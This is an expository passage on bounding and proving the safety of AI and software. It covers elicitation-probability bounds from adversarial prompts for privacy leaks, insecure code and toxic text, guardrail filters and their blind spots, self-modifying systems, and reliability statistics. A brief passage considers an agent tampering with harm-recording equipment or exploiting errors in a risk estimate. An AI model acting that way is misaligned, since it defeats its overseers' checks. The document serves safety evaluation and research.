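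The possible answers form a tree where each branch adds a token. Running the model once on a partial answer gives the probability of each possible next token. BEAVER always takes the most likely unresolved branch, running the model to extend the answer if it is unfinished, or using a judge program to classify it as safe or unsafe if it is complete. At any moment, the elicitation probability is at least the total probability of the answers found unsafe, and at most that total plus the probability of all unresolved branches.

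In one example, a user asks a toy model for a command that lists all files, and the judge forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has found harmless commands with a total probability of 58% and a command that deletes the home folder with a probability of 9%. The other 33% is unresolved, so the elicitation probability is between 9% and 42%. The lower limit rises to 17% if the judge may also reject unfinished answers, because 17% of answers begin with a forbidden command and are unsafe whatever follows.

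BEAVER stops when every unresolved partial answer has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one partial answer per run can reach this point in fewer runs. A partial answer is at least as likely as any of its continuations, so every such method must extend all the partial answers with probabilities above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

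Bounds can be wide even when the tolerance is small, because thousands of answers can each fall just below it. For example, a model can phrase a refusal in very many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues measured this effect on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 300 prompts designed to elicit insecure code and 300 designed to elicit toxic text.

| Tolerance | Insecure code: average width of bounds | Insecure code: runs per prompt | Toxic text: average width of bounds | Toxic text: runs per prompt |
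|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39.3 points | 219 | 26.8 points | 82 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24.7 points | 1,161 | 22.4 points | 561 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15.3 points | 6,126 | 17.8 points | 4,068 |

Answers in these tests had at most 32 tokens, so 561 runs would produce about 17 ordinary sampled answers. A 95% interval from 17 answers can be 50 points wide, while BEAVER's bounds are narrower and certain. But 4,068 runs would produce 127 answers, which give an interval at most about 18 points wide. With more runs than that, sampling narrows the interval faster than BEAVER does, but the interval can miss the true value up to 5% of the time.

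BEAVER works best when a few short answers have most of the probability. On prompts that ask for an email address, the average gap between its upper and lower bounds was at most 4.3 points for each of five open models, after 15 to 26 runs per prompt.

The length limit matters for safety too, since an answer that would turn harmful at the 33rd token counts as safe. Reasoning models are even harder to bound because they write out long chains of thought before answering. For these, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled a chain and bounded only the short answer that followed it. With one DeepSeek model, nine of ten coding prompts were provably risky after some chains and provably safe after others, so bounds for one chain are weak evidence about the prompt as a whole.

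### From one prompt to many

To cover a distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random and run BEAVER on each. They call a prompt risky if BEAVER proves that its elicitation probability is above 10%. They then use the number of risky prompts in the sample to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution.

Their privacy test uses names and email addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron. Each prompt lists five people with their addresses, then names a sixth person and asks for the next address. Instructions before the prompt press the model not to refuse. The judge counts an answer as a violation if it contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses.

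Of 300 such prompts, between 145 and 162 were risky, depending on the model. The lowest of the five 95% intervals runs from 42.6% to 54.1%, so for each model at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution are risky, with 95% confidence. For a claim about all five models at once, it is safer to use the 99% intervals, the lowest of which begins at 40.8%. The paper's introduction extends the 42% figure to all tasks, but this contradicts its own results, in which the lowest intervals begin at 27% for insecure code and about 14% for toxic text.

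The 42% figure applies to 10,000 prompts that the researchers built from 50 names and one set of adversarial instructions, not to the requests of ordinary users. The judge also does not distinguish between an address the model memorised and one it guessed from the pattern of the other five. The result shows that these models readily complete such lists, but it is weaker evidence that they reveal secrets.

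*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining distributions like this one. A developer arranges related questions or facts in a network, and the program draws random combinations from it and turns them into prompts. For a multi-turn test, it can follow a random path through related harmful questions. The draws must be independent, so the judge must assess each case without access to earlier ones. Lumos then uses the results to calculate a confidence interval, whose width depends mainly on the number of prompts.

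Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER within Lumos and found with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on their adversarial prompts. They also tested Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, on simulated right turns in the rain, and at least 90% of its driving advice was incorrect or unsafe. That figure combines both kinds of error, so it does not give the rate of unsafe advice alone.

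### Bounds on one side only

Some methods give only a lower or only an upper bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the tree of possible answers for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the true elicitation probability, however much of the tree remains unexplored. They guide the search with an unproven rule of thumb, favouring branches where the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful answers. If the rule is poor, the bound is looser but still correct.

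In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and used a simple word list to judge whether its answers were harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the best lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was about 6 × 10^−7. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an interval from 0 to about 5%. These results prove that the model can give a harmful answer, but leave the probability uncertain by a factor of more than 80,000.

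Each bound also holds only for one set of sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.2, the lower bound for the same prompt was about 4 × 10^−19. The method can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe, because it never gives an upper bound below 100%. Nazeri and colleagues suggest retraining the model on the harmful answers they find.

A safety claim needs an upper limit on risk, and *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) provides one for a model whose answers pass through a filter. A second model, the guardrail, checks each statement as the first model writes it, and the system rewrites any statement that seems unsafe. The researchers then run the system on a set of calibration prompts, average the guardrail's risk scores, and add a margin for chance. With their formula, an average score of 5% on 520 prompts gives an upper limit of about 7.4% with 95% confidence.

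The proof by Kang and colleagues limits only the average risk, although they word their theorem as if it limited the risk of each answer. The guardrail's own score also serves as the measure of risk, so a harmful answer that the guardrail fails to recognise passes the filter and lowers the certified risk. They acknowledge that the certificate depends on the guardrail's quality and that new kinds of request could invalidate it.

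### Proof, statistics and choice

| Method | Proved with certainty | True with a stated confidence | Depends on a choice | Width of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact splitting | Number of unsafe inputs | Nothing | Input range, rounding, definition of unsafe | Zero |
| CountingProVe | Nothing about the rate | Limits on the violation rate | The same | 2.3 to 4.8 points |
| BEAVER, one prompt | Limits on the elicitation probability | Nothing | Judge, answer length, temperature | Up to 4 points on average for email addresses, 22 to 39 for toxic text |
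| BEAVER, many prompts | Limits for each sampled prompt | Share of risky prompts | The same, and the distribution of prompts | 6 to 12 points with 300 prompts |
| Lumos with an ordinary judge | Nothing about the rate | Rate of good or bad answers | Judge and distribution of prompts | Depends on the number of prompts |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Lower limit on the elicitation probability | Nothing | Judge and sampling settings | No useful upper limit |
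| C-SafeGen | Nothing about the rate | Upper limit on the average risk score | Guardrail and calibration prompts | No lower limit |

Suppose a developer wants to show that at most one request in a million has an elicitation probability above 10%. By the rule of three, the developer would need about three million random requests from the deployment distribution, all of them provably below 10%. BEAVER averaged about five seconds per prompt when it processed many at once, so this would take about 160 days on one graphics processor, and less on several. Getting an answer for every request is harder. On the adversarial prompts for Qwen3-4B, BEAVER could not determine whether the probability was above or below 10% for 143 of 300 coding prompts and 104 of 300 toxicity prompts. To show instead that each request's elicitation probability is below one in a million, the developer would need the unresolved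 share to be below one in a million too, but it averaged more than 15% even at the strictest tolerance tested.

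## What a proof about one design establishes

A *constructive proof of safety* shows that one specified design meets its safety property on every input that the proof's assumptions cover, whereas counting and sampling measure how much of a system's behaviour is unsafe. Such a proof can be very short even when there are too many inputs to count.

### A heating controller with a limiter

Suppose a neural network controls the heating in a large building. From the weather forecast and hundreds of sensor readings, it computes a temperature y for the water in the radiators. Nobody understands how it arrives at y. Before the number reaches the boiler, a limiter cuts it off at 60 degrees:

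output = y if y ≤ 60, and 60 otherwise.

The safety property is that the output never exceeds 60. The proof has two cases.

1. If y ≤ 60, the output is y, which is at most 60.
2. Otherwise, the output is 60.

Every input falls under one of these cases, so the property always holds, regardless of how often each input occurs, how the developers trained the network, or whether an attacker controls the sensors.

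If programs are strings of bytes and such a limiter takes up 20 of them, only about one string in 10^48 has it at any given position, but that rarity doesn't make this controller any less safe. A high share of safe designs wouldn't make a given design safe either. If 999 of a company's 1,000 controllers stay below 60 degrees and the last one always outputs 90, the last one is still dangerous. Similarly, the density-one theorem about halting doesn't settle whether a particular payroll program will halt. The proportion is useful to someone who has to pick a controller without examining it, but it adds nothing for someone who has the proof.

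Even this proof assumes that y is a number. In standard computer arithmetic, dividing zero by zero gives a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something comes out false. The limiter above still outputs 60, because "NaN ≤ 60" is false. But a programmer might have written "if y > 60, output 60; otherwise, output y", which gives the same output for every number but passes NaN to the boiler.

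### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of a program's behaviour, meaning what it outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it. Properties of a program's text, such as having at most 100 lines, are not behavioural and are often easy to check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states the theorem for safety properties. People sometimes take the theorem to mean that nobody can prove an AI system safe, but it only rules out an algorithm that decides correctly for every program.

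The 60-degree cap shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a checker could decide for every program whether it ever outputs more than 60. For any program M and input i, we can write a new program that runs M on i, discards the result and then outputs 90. The new program breaks the cap if M halts on i, and otherwise it runs forever without outputting anything. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether M halts on i. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

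So no single procedure can give a correct yes or no for every program. A procedure can still give correct answers for many programs and return "don't know" for the rest, and it can still be possible to prove something about one chosen program. The proof for the heating controller avoids the difficulty because it doesn't depend on how the network computes y. If any other program replaced the network, even one whose behaviour nobody can predict, the output would still never exceed 60.

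Engineers also don't have to judge every program. They choose what to build, so they can discard a design they can't prove safe, even if it is safe.

### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem. They propose starting with a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Any system that engineers build from these in finitely many steps also has the property. There are infinitely many such systems, and a computer could list them one after another.

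A system built from safe parts isn't always safe. If an output is safe when it is at most 60, the average of two safe outputs is also safe, but their sum can be as high as 120. Each way of combining parts therefore needs its own proof.

Melo and colleagues illustrate the idea with halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. If its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a computer could in principle check the output for all 2^L inputs, but this is practical only for very short inputs. Melo and colleagues mention 2^80 as a manageable size, which corresponds to inputs of ten letters at eight bits per letter.

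Their more practical design is a filter. While the system runs, a judge program checks each output. If the judge rejects it, the system gives a fallback output that the judge is known to accept. The heating limiter is a filter whose judge checks whether y is at most 60 and whose fallback is 60. The design works for any model that always finishes, including a large language model that has to stop after a fixed number of tokens.

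The proof is correct, but it establishes only that the judge would accept every output. For the heating controller, the judge is a single comparison, but nobody has a program that can correctly judge whether a text contains working instructions for making a nerve agent. If the judge is another neural network, the proof shows only that this second network would accept every output. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output. A chatbot can always refuse, but an autopilot in a storm may have no command known to be safe.

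Loops are a further problem because an agent calls its model repeatedly, and the loop may never end even though each call does. The judge also checks only one output at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up over many acceptable steps. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps, and argue that once a system is guaranteed to halt, its other behavioural properties become decidable.

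That is true if the length of the input is also fixed, but otherwise halting is not enough. For example, a program could read a number n, run some machine for n steps, and output 90 if the machine has stopped by then and 20 if it has not. This program always halts, but anyone who could decide whether it ever outputs 90 could decide whether the machine ever stops.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

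Gumbau Mezquita argues that this approach fails for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the paper as a system that can compute anything a computer can and can rewrite its own code without limit. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, although it may take an impossibly long time. But a system that keeps rewriting itself would need a guarantee that also covers whatever it becomes.

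Two results support the argument. The first is a 1950 theorem by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can list all the statements, in a standard logical language, that are true of every finite structure. Being able to check any one finite machine therefore does not provide a method for proving things about all of them. The second applies Rice's theorem to changes in a system. No algorithm can decide, for every safe system and every rule for rewriting it, whether the next version will be safe. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. Putting a second AGI in charge of the first doesn't help, because the second is just as hard to verify.

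Like Rice's theorem, these results are about all systems at once, so they do not show that any particular system will lose its safety property. Suppose the heating network can rewrite itself any number of times but cannot change the limiter. Although its behaviour keeps changing, the same two cases prove that no future version of the controller will send the boiler a number above 60. If the paper's conclusion is meant to apply to each system, this controller is a counterexample.

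Gumbau Mezquita describes such protective layers as sacrifices, because the system gives up some of its freedom to change. That is fair, but the sacrifice can be small. A system could be free to rewrite everything except a small proof checker. Each new version would run only if the checker accepted a proof that it meets the safety property. The system would sometimes have to give up a safe improvement because it could not find a proof.

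The checker doesn't need to be as capable as the system it supervises, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. This is also why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses of language models. If a model produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The tension between generality and proof therefore comes mostly from the safety property. A cap on a number still holds however much the system behind it modifies itself. But nobody can write the judge for a property such as "never helps anyone commit a serious crime", even for a system that never changes.

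### Proofs about real software

Until recently, proofs about real software were rare because they took so much work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of C code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for each line of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a program that translates C into machine code, as another landmark.

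Such proofs now take far less human work because of AI. In February 2026 the company Theorem reported that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on program verification from one proof language to another, with proofs that the translations were right. This took about two days of human work instead of an estimated 2.75 years.

In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a joint project with Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

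The Russian technology site OpenNET explains the method in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). For each library, OSS-Fuzz already had a small test program that feeds the library inputs and watches for crashes. The researchers automatically turned these test programs into *specifications*, which formally state what must be proved and what is assumed about the surroundings. Each specification required that the test program not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof about the compiled machine code, and a separate program, Rocq, checked it. A typical proof ran to 600,000 lines for 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

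There are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes, so testing could not cover a noticeable share of them, and some bugs appear only under specific conditions. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the news outlet РБК-Украина, reports that one bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Another bug depended on the order in which a program handled its files. Claude repaired the bugs it found and then proved the property for the repaired code.

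The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the test programs call into the libraries, so they do not cover code that no test program reaches. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, run on a RISC-V processor and use a simulated version of the Linux operating system. Most laptops and phones have other kinds of processor and run different machine code compiled from the same source. The proofs do not cover that code, though users of these devices still benefit from the repaired bugs. A library that never crashes can also still give wrong answers. According to РБК-Украина, Anthropic stresses that verified software is not free of bugs.

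### World model, specification, verifier

A proof about a computer program needs only a description of the computer, but a proof that a system won't cause harm also needs a description of the world the system acts in. The limiter guarantees that the number sent to the boiler is at most 60. To prove that the water itself stays at or below 60 degrees, an engineer needs a model of how the boiler and pipes respond.

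In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme called *guaranteed safe AI* that makes this explicit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as having a world model, a specification of which states of the world are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or a way of acting would violate the specification. The world model can assign probabilities to several hypotheses, in which case the guarantee is also a probability.

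ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on this idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI. One part of the programme is developing a language for writing world models, specifications and proofs. In another part, ARIA planned to give an eight-figure sum to a new organisation that would build AI systems specialised in using that language. The newsletter *July October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that ARIA cancelled this second part in 2025. ARIA explained that general AI models were improving so fast that they would reach the technical goals anyway, and that the money would do more good spent on the tools.

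Claude's 180 million lines of proof, written a year later, suggest the agency was right about proof writing. They aren't evidence about world models, because the only world they describe is a processor and a simulated operating system. The newsletter's author supports this kind of research but has doubts about the word "guaranteed", and prefers to think of proofs as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

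### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues look for an upper limit on the true probability of harm that holds even though nobody knows which world model is right. They imagine a committee of experts, each with a different theory of the world. If one of them is right but nobody knows which, the safe course is to act on the most pessimistic estimate of harm. This would rule out almost every action if some experts held far-fetched theories, so the method drops theories that the evidence has made implausible.

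Each theory starts with a *prior probability*, its plausibility before any data. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted them well and lowers that of the others, giving each theory a *posterior probability*. Since the data come from the true theory, they seldom lower its probability by much. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for any δ between 0 and 1, the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. This holds because one divided by the true theory's posterior does not grow on average. For example, a positive quantity that does not grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

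Now rank the theories by their posteriors, and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Choose α below δ times the true theory's prior. The combined weight is never more than 1, so unless the unlikely event above occurs, the true theory always stays on the list. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is therefore true at every moment that

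true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory on the list.

Suppose there are 100 theories, each with a prior of 1%, and δ is 5%. Then α must be below 0.0005. A theory with a posterior of 2% stays on the list, and if it predicts a 10% risk from an action, the limit for that action is at least 10%. A theory with a posterior of one in a million drops off the list, no matter how high a risk it predicts.

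The limit can serve as a filter like the one that Melo and colleagues describe. Before each action, the system computes the limit as an estimate of the risk and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. Bengio and colleagues tried this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The payouts depended on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 theories about what the pattern was. The machine exploded if a payout exceeded a threshold, which made the most profitable arms the most dangerous.

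When α was close to 1, the filter rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, explosions were rare, but the filter rejected nearly everything and the agent earned little. At values in between, the filter did about as well as a simpler one that averages the risk over all the theories. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so the guarantee holds only if α is below 0.001, or below 0.00005 for 95% confidence. The proof therefore applies only when α is close to 0, where the agent was least useful.

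Even a correct limit on each action allows risk to build up over many actions. The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is among those considered. This is easy to arrange for a slot machine with 1,024 possible patterns, but much harder for the real world. For realistic problems, a neural network would also have to approximate the posteriors. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, and ask how to ensure that an agent doesn't learn to exploit mistakes in the risk estimate.

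They are more hopeful about a different kind of cheating, in which an agent tampers with the equipment that records harm. As long as the equipment works, the theories "this action causes harm" and "this action causes a record of harm" fit the data equally well, so both are likely to stay on the list if α is small enough. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the filter can reject the first attempt to tamper.

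### Harm that the specification omits

The heating controller could switch the boiler off all winter and let the pipes freeze, or heat the water to 60 degrees and scald a child, and every output would still meet its specification. Once someone has thought of these dangers, an engineer can add a lower limit or reduce the upper one. But a system's designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong when people start to use it, as Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, an article about companies that verify software with AI.

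Some specifications are useful without much foresight. Almost no program should write outside its own memory, for example, and a proof that a program never does so rules out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. Specifications of what a particular program should do are harder to get right.

In an experiment by Anthropic, researchers gave a version of Claude the source code of older software containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software should have followed. In one of the methods they tried, the model attempted an informal proof that the code was correct. It found all 21 bugs this way when the researchers told it the rule, but only eight when it had to work out the rule from the code, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The sample is small, but the result suggests that much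 of the difficulty lies in knowing what to prove.

People also have to check that a formal specification means what they intended, because no proof can establish that. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work was on definitions and statements, which reviewers went through dozens of times. For a full cryptographic protocol, reviewers may have to read a thousand lines.

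Testing can help show whether a formal description is accurate. As part of the October project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The researchers then compared this interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, so roughly 850 programs gave different results. The differences were known edge cases. This kind of test is possible because there is a standard Python interpreter to compare with, but there is no such reference for harmless behaviour in general.

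### Hardware, people and unproved assumptions

Every proof rests on unproved assumptions. An Ethereum Foundation review examined the assumptions behind the published proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. They include normal assumptions, such as the correctness of the software that checks the proofs and of the translation of the processor's official description. They also include less usual ones, such as the consistency of the system's memory and the correctness of the mechanism that joins statements about its separate parts. Someone told only that a system is "formally verified" would not know about these assumptions.

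Proof checkers have had bugs too, but this is probably the least worrying of the gaps. Because a checker's core is small, programmers have written several independent checkers for the proof language Lean, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

A bigger limitation of the proof is that machines fail and people interfere with them. If the boiler's valve sticks, or a technician bypasses the limiter because the tenants are cold, the water can get hotter than 60 degrees. Engineers can deal with the valve as they do with worn parts in aircraft, by measuring failure rates and adding independent backups. They have no equally good way to deal with the technician. A world model could include people who bypass safety devices, but nobody knows how to model human behaviour accurately enough to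 prove much about it.

### What nobody has proved about language models

No proof covers the general behaviour of a large language model. Exact counts of unsafe inputs are feasible only for very small networks, and computed bounds cover one prompt at a time. A proof also needs a formal definition of a harmful reply, so more computing power alone would not be enough.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. The proof lets an outside tester confirm that the company is serving the same model the tester examined. But a harmful reply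 would get just as valid a proof as a harmless one. The developers also don't promise that the running code matches the protocol they proved correct.

Proofs can currently establish more about the software around a model than about the model itself. Suppose an agent can reach a company's database only through a program that provably never deletes anything. Whatever the agent writes, it can't delete records by that route, for the same reason that the heating network can't send the boiler a number above 60. This works when the harm is an action that a program can recognise and block, but not when the harm comes from what a person does after reading the model's answer, as with bad medical advice or a convincing lie.

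## Combining a proof with a measured failure rate

A proof addresses whether a program ever fails, while tests measure how often it fails. To combine them, reliability engineers estimate the probability that the program is *perfect*, meaning that it never fails in its intended use. A valid proof can greatly increase this probability, but not to 100%, because the specification or the assumptions may be wrong.

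### The probability of perfection

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, noticed that people who build or approve life-critical software think an extra round of checking raises the chance that the software has no dangerous faults, rather than lowering its failure rate. This makes sense, because someone who has checked every branch of a short program has reason to believe that no fault is left, but no idea how often a missed fault would cause a failure.

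The difference matters most over long periods. If a program is perfect with probability P, and otherwise fails each use with probability q, the chance of no failures in n independent uses is

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same, so the chance never drops below P. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights over 30 years. A critical program would need a failure probability below about 3 in 100 million per flight to have a 90% chance of completing all of them without failing. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 100 million failure-free test flights, by the rule of three. A justified 90% belief that the program is perfect gives the same assurance without any test flights.

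That belief leaves open what happens in the other 10% of cases. The first Ariane 5 rocket had a guidance fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it. Testing is therefore still useful after a proof, because it limits how bad the program can be if the proof missed something.

### A tested system with a simple backup

In the early 1990s, British engineers had to assess the system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. It has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor alone. Channel A runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim they are free of mistakes, so its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. Channel B is hard-wired and much simpler, so it may have no design faults.

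Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two complex channels, because a demand that defeats one is more likely to be hard for the other too. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the problem by asking how likely B is to be imperfect, instead of how often it fails. Write p for the chance that A fails on a random demand, and r for the chance that B is imperfect. Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

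chance that both fail ≤ (chance that A fails, given that B is imperfect) × r = p × r.

The last step works because imperfection is a fact about B as a whole, not about the present demand. For someone who already knows p, learning that B has a flaw somewhere doesn't change the chance that A fails this time. If p is 10^-3 and r is 10^-2, the chance that both fail is at most

10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5.

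The argument holds even if an imperfect B fails every time A does, so it does not require the two channels to fail independently. Suppose 100 reactors have backups from a process that produces a flawed design one time in 100. Ninety-nine reactors have a perfect backup, and the other may have a useless one, so its two channels could fail together on one demand in 1,000. The average over all 100 reactors is then one in 100,000.

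However, no individual reactor has to have that failure rate. A system that failed on average once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly fail at least once in a million. This system has at most a 1% chance of ever failing, but if it has the flawed backup, it could fail about 1,000 times in a million demands.

Littlewood and Rushby interpret aviation's certification rules similarly. In their view, the checks that DO-178 requires mainly provide evidence that the software is perfect. This would explain how regulators can accept certified software without measuring its failure rate.

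### How dependence returns

In practice nobody knows p and r exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. If A fails a test, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, which would cast doubt on B as well.

As an extreme case, suppose that all the doubt comes from a 1% chance of such a misunderstanding. If it has happened, A fails on 10% of demands and B is certainly imperfect. Otherwise, both are perfect. On average, p is still 10^-3 and r still 10^-2. But the chance that both channels fail could be as high as 1% × 10%, or 10^-3, a hundred times the product of the averages.

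Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for mistakes that affect both channels, and assuming that the system always fails if there is one. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × p × r.

They suggest 10^-5 for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for failures with a common cause. The total for the example is then about 2 × 10^-5. The total can't fall below C, so if p and r both fell to 10^-4, their product would be 10^-8 but the total would still be just above 10^-5.

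An assessor who cannot say how the doubts about A and B are connected can claim much less. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) gives the example of an assessor who is 95% sure that A fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% sure that B's chance of imperfection is below 1%. This assessor can conclude only that the system's expected failure probability is below about 5%, because both claims might be wrong together, and in that case A might always fail and B might fail with it. To get a useful limit, the assessor also has to say how bad each channel could be if the claim about it is wrong.

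### One program and many clean tests

The same idea works for a single program. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect, and it then passes 10,000 independent, realistic tests. A perfect program passes them all for certain, and an imperfect one does so with probability (1 − q)^n. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next use fails is

(1 − P) · q · (1 − q)^n / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

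Nobody knows q, so the cautious choice is the value that makes this chance largest. If q were large, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it, and if it were tiny, failures would be too rare to matter much, so the worst value lies in between. Dropping the second term of the denominator can only make the fraction larger, which means that the chance is at most

[(1 − P)/P] · q · (1 − q)^n.

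The product q(1 − q)^n is largest when q is 1/(n + 1), here about one in 10,000. At that value (1 − q)^n is about 0.37, and the limit is

(0.1/0.9) × 10^-4 × 0.37 ≈ 4 × 10^-6,

or about 4 in a million. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, use this formula to estimate the risk of catastrophic failures in an underwater robot.

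An assessor who is unsure about q may spread belief over many values. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) proves that no such spread gives a worse result than the worst single value. Clean tests are the strongest evidence against the highest failure rates, so passing them shifts belief towards the lower rates and makes the program look better.

The result depends heavily on the initial belief in perfection. The same calculation, without the shortcut in the denominator, gives these limits after 10,000 clean tests.

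| Initial belief in perfection | Worst-case chance that the next use fails |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4 in a million |
| 50% | 28 in a million |
| 10% | 110 in a million |
| 1% | 260 in a million |

This is the simplest case of *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, then works out the worst conclusion compatible with them. Choosing a pessimistic starting point doesn't have the same effect. For example, an assessor might assume that an imperfect program is equally likely to have any failure probability from 0 to 1, and so fails half the time on average. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that this makes the conclusion more optimistic, because a few clean tests are enough to rule out programs that fail that often. If the assessor is 90% confident that the program is perfect and it then passes 10,000 tests without failing, the chance of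 failure on the next use comes out at about one in a billion, some 3,500 times lower than the worst case.

A single failure proves that the program is not perfect. If the assessor has no other justified belief about its failure rate, the worst case is that it fails every time. Strigini and Povyakalo think this result is appropriate, since engineers normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product and look for the cause when it fails.

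The method requires far more testing when the assessor doesn't claim that perfection is likely. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, considered reactor software and treated every failure probability as equally likely before testing. By their method, 4,602 demands without failure support a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be free of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only the total belief that this starting assumption gives to each of three ranges of failure probability, and took the worst case within each range. The same claim then required 46,861, 39,294 or 40,440 demands without failure, depending on where the top range began.

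By Strigini and Povyakalo's method, an assessor who is 90% confident that the system is perfect could make the same claim after only about 160 demands without a failure. Almost all of the assurance would then come from that prior confidence, so the 90% figure needs at least as much scrutiny as the tests.

### When the tests may be linked

These calculations assume that test results are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the assessor to doubt this. In the extreme case, the results are so closely linked that a program that passes the first test will pass all the others, however unreliable it is in general. If failures are independent, even a program that fails once in 100,000 uses will fail a test, given enough tests.

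A long clean run can therefore make an assessor more suspicious. If the assessor believes the program is very reliable but not perfect, worst-case confidence in it first rises with the number of clean tests and then falls. In one example with 100,000 clean tests, allowing a 0.35% chance that the results were linked raised the 99% upper limit on the failure probability from about 0.005% to 10%.

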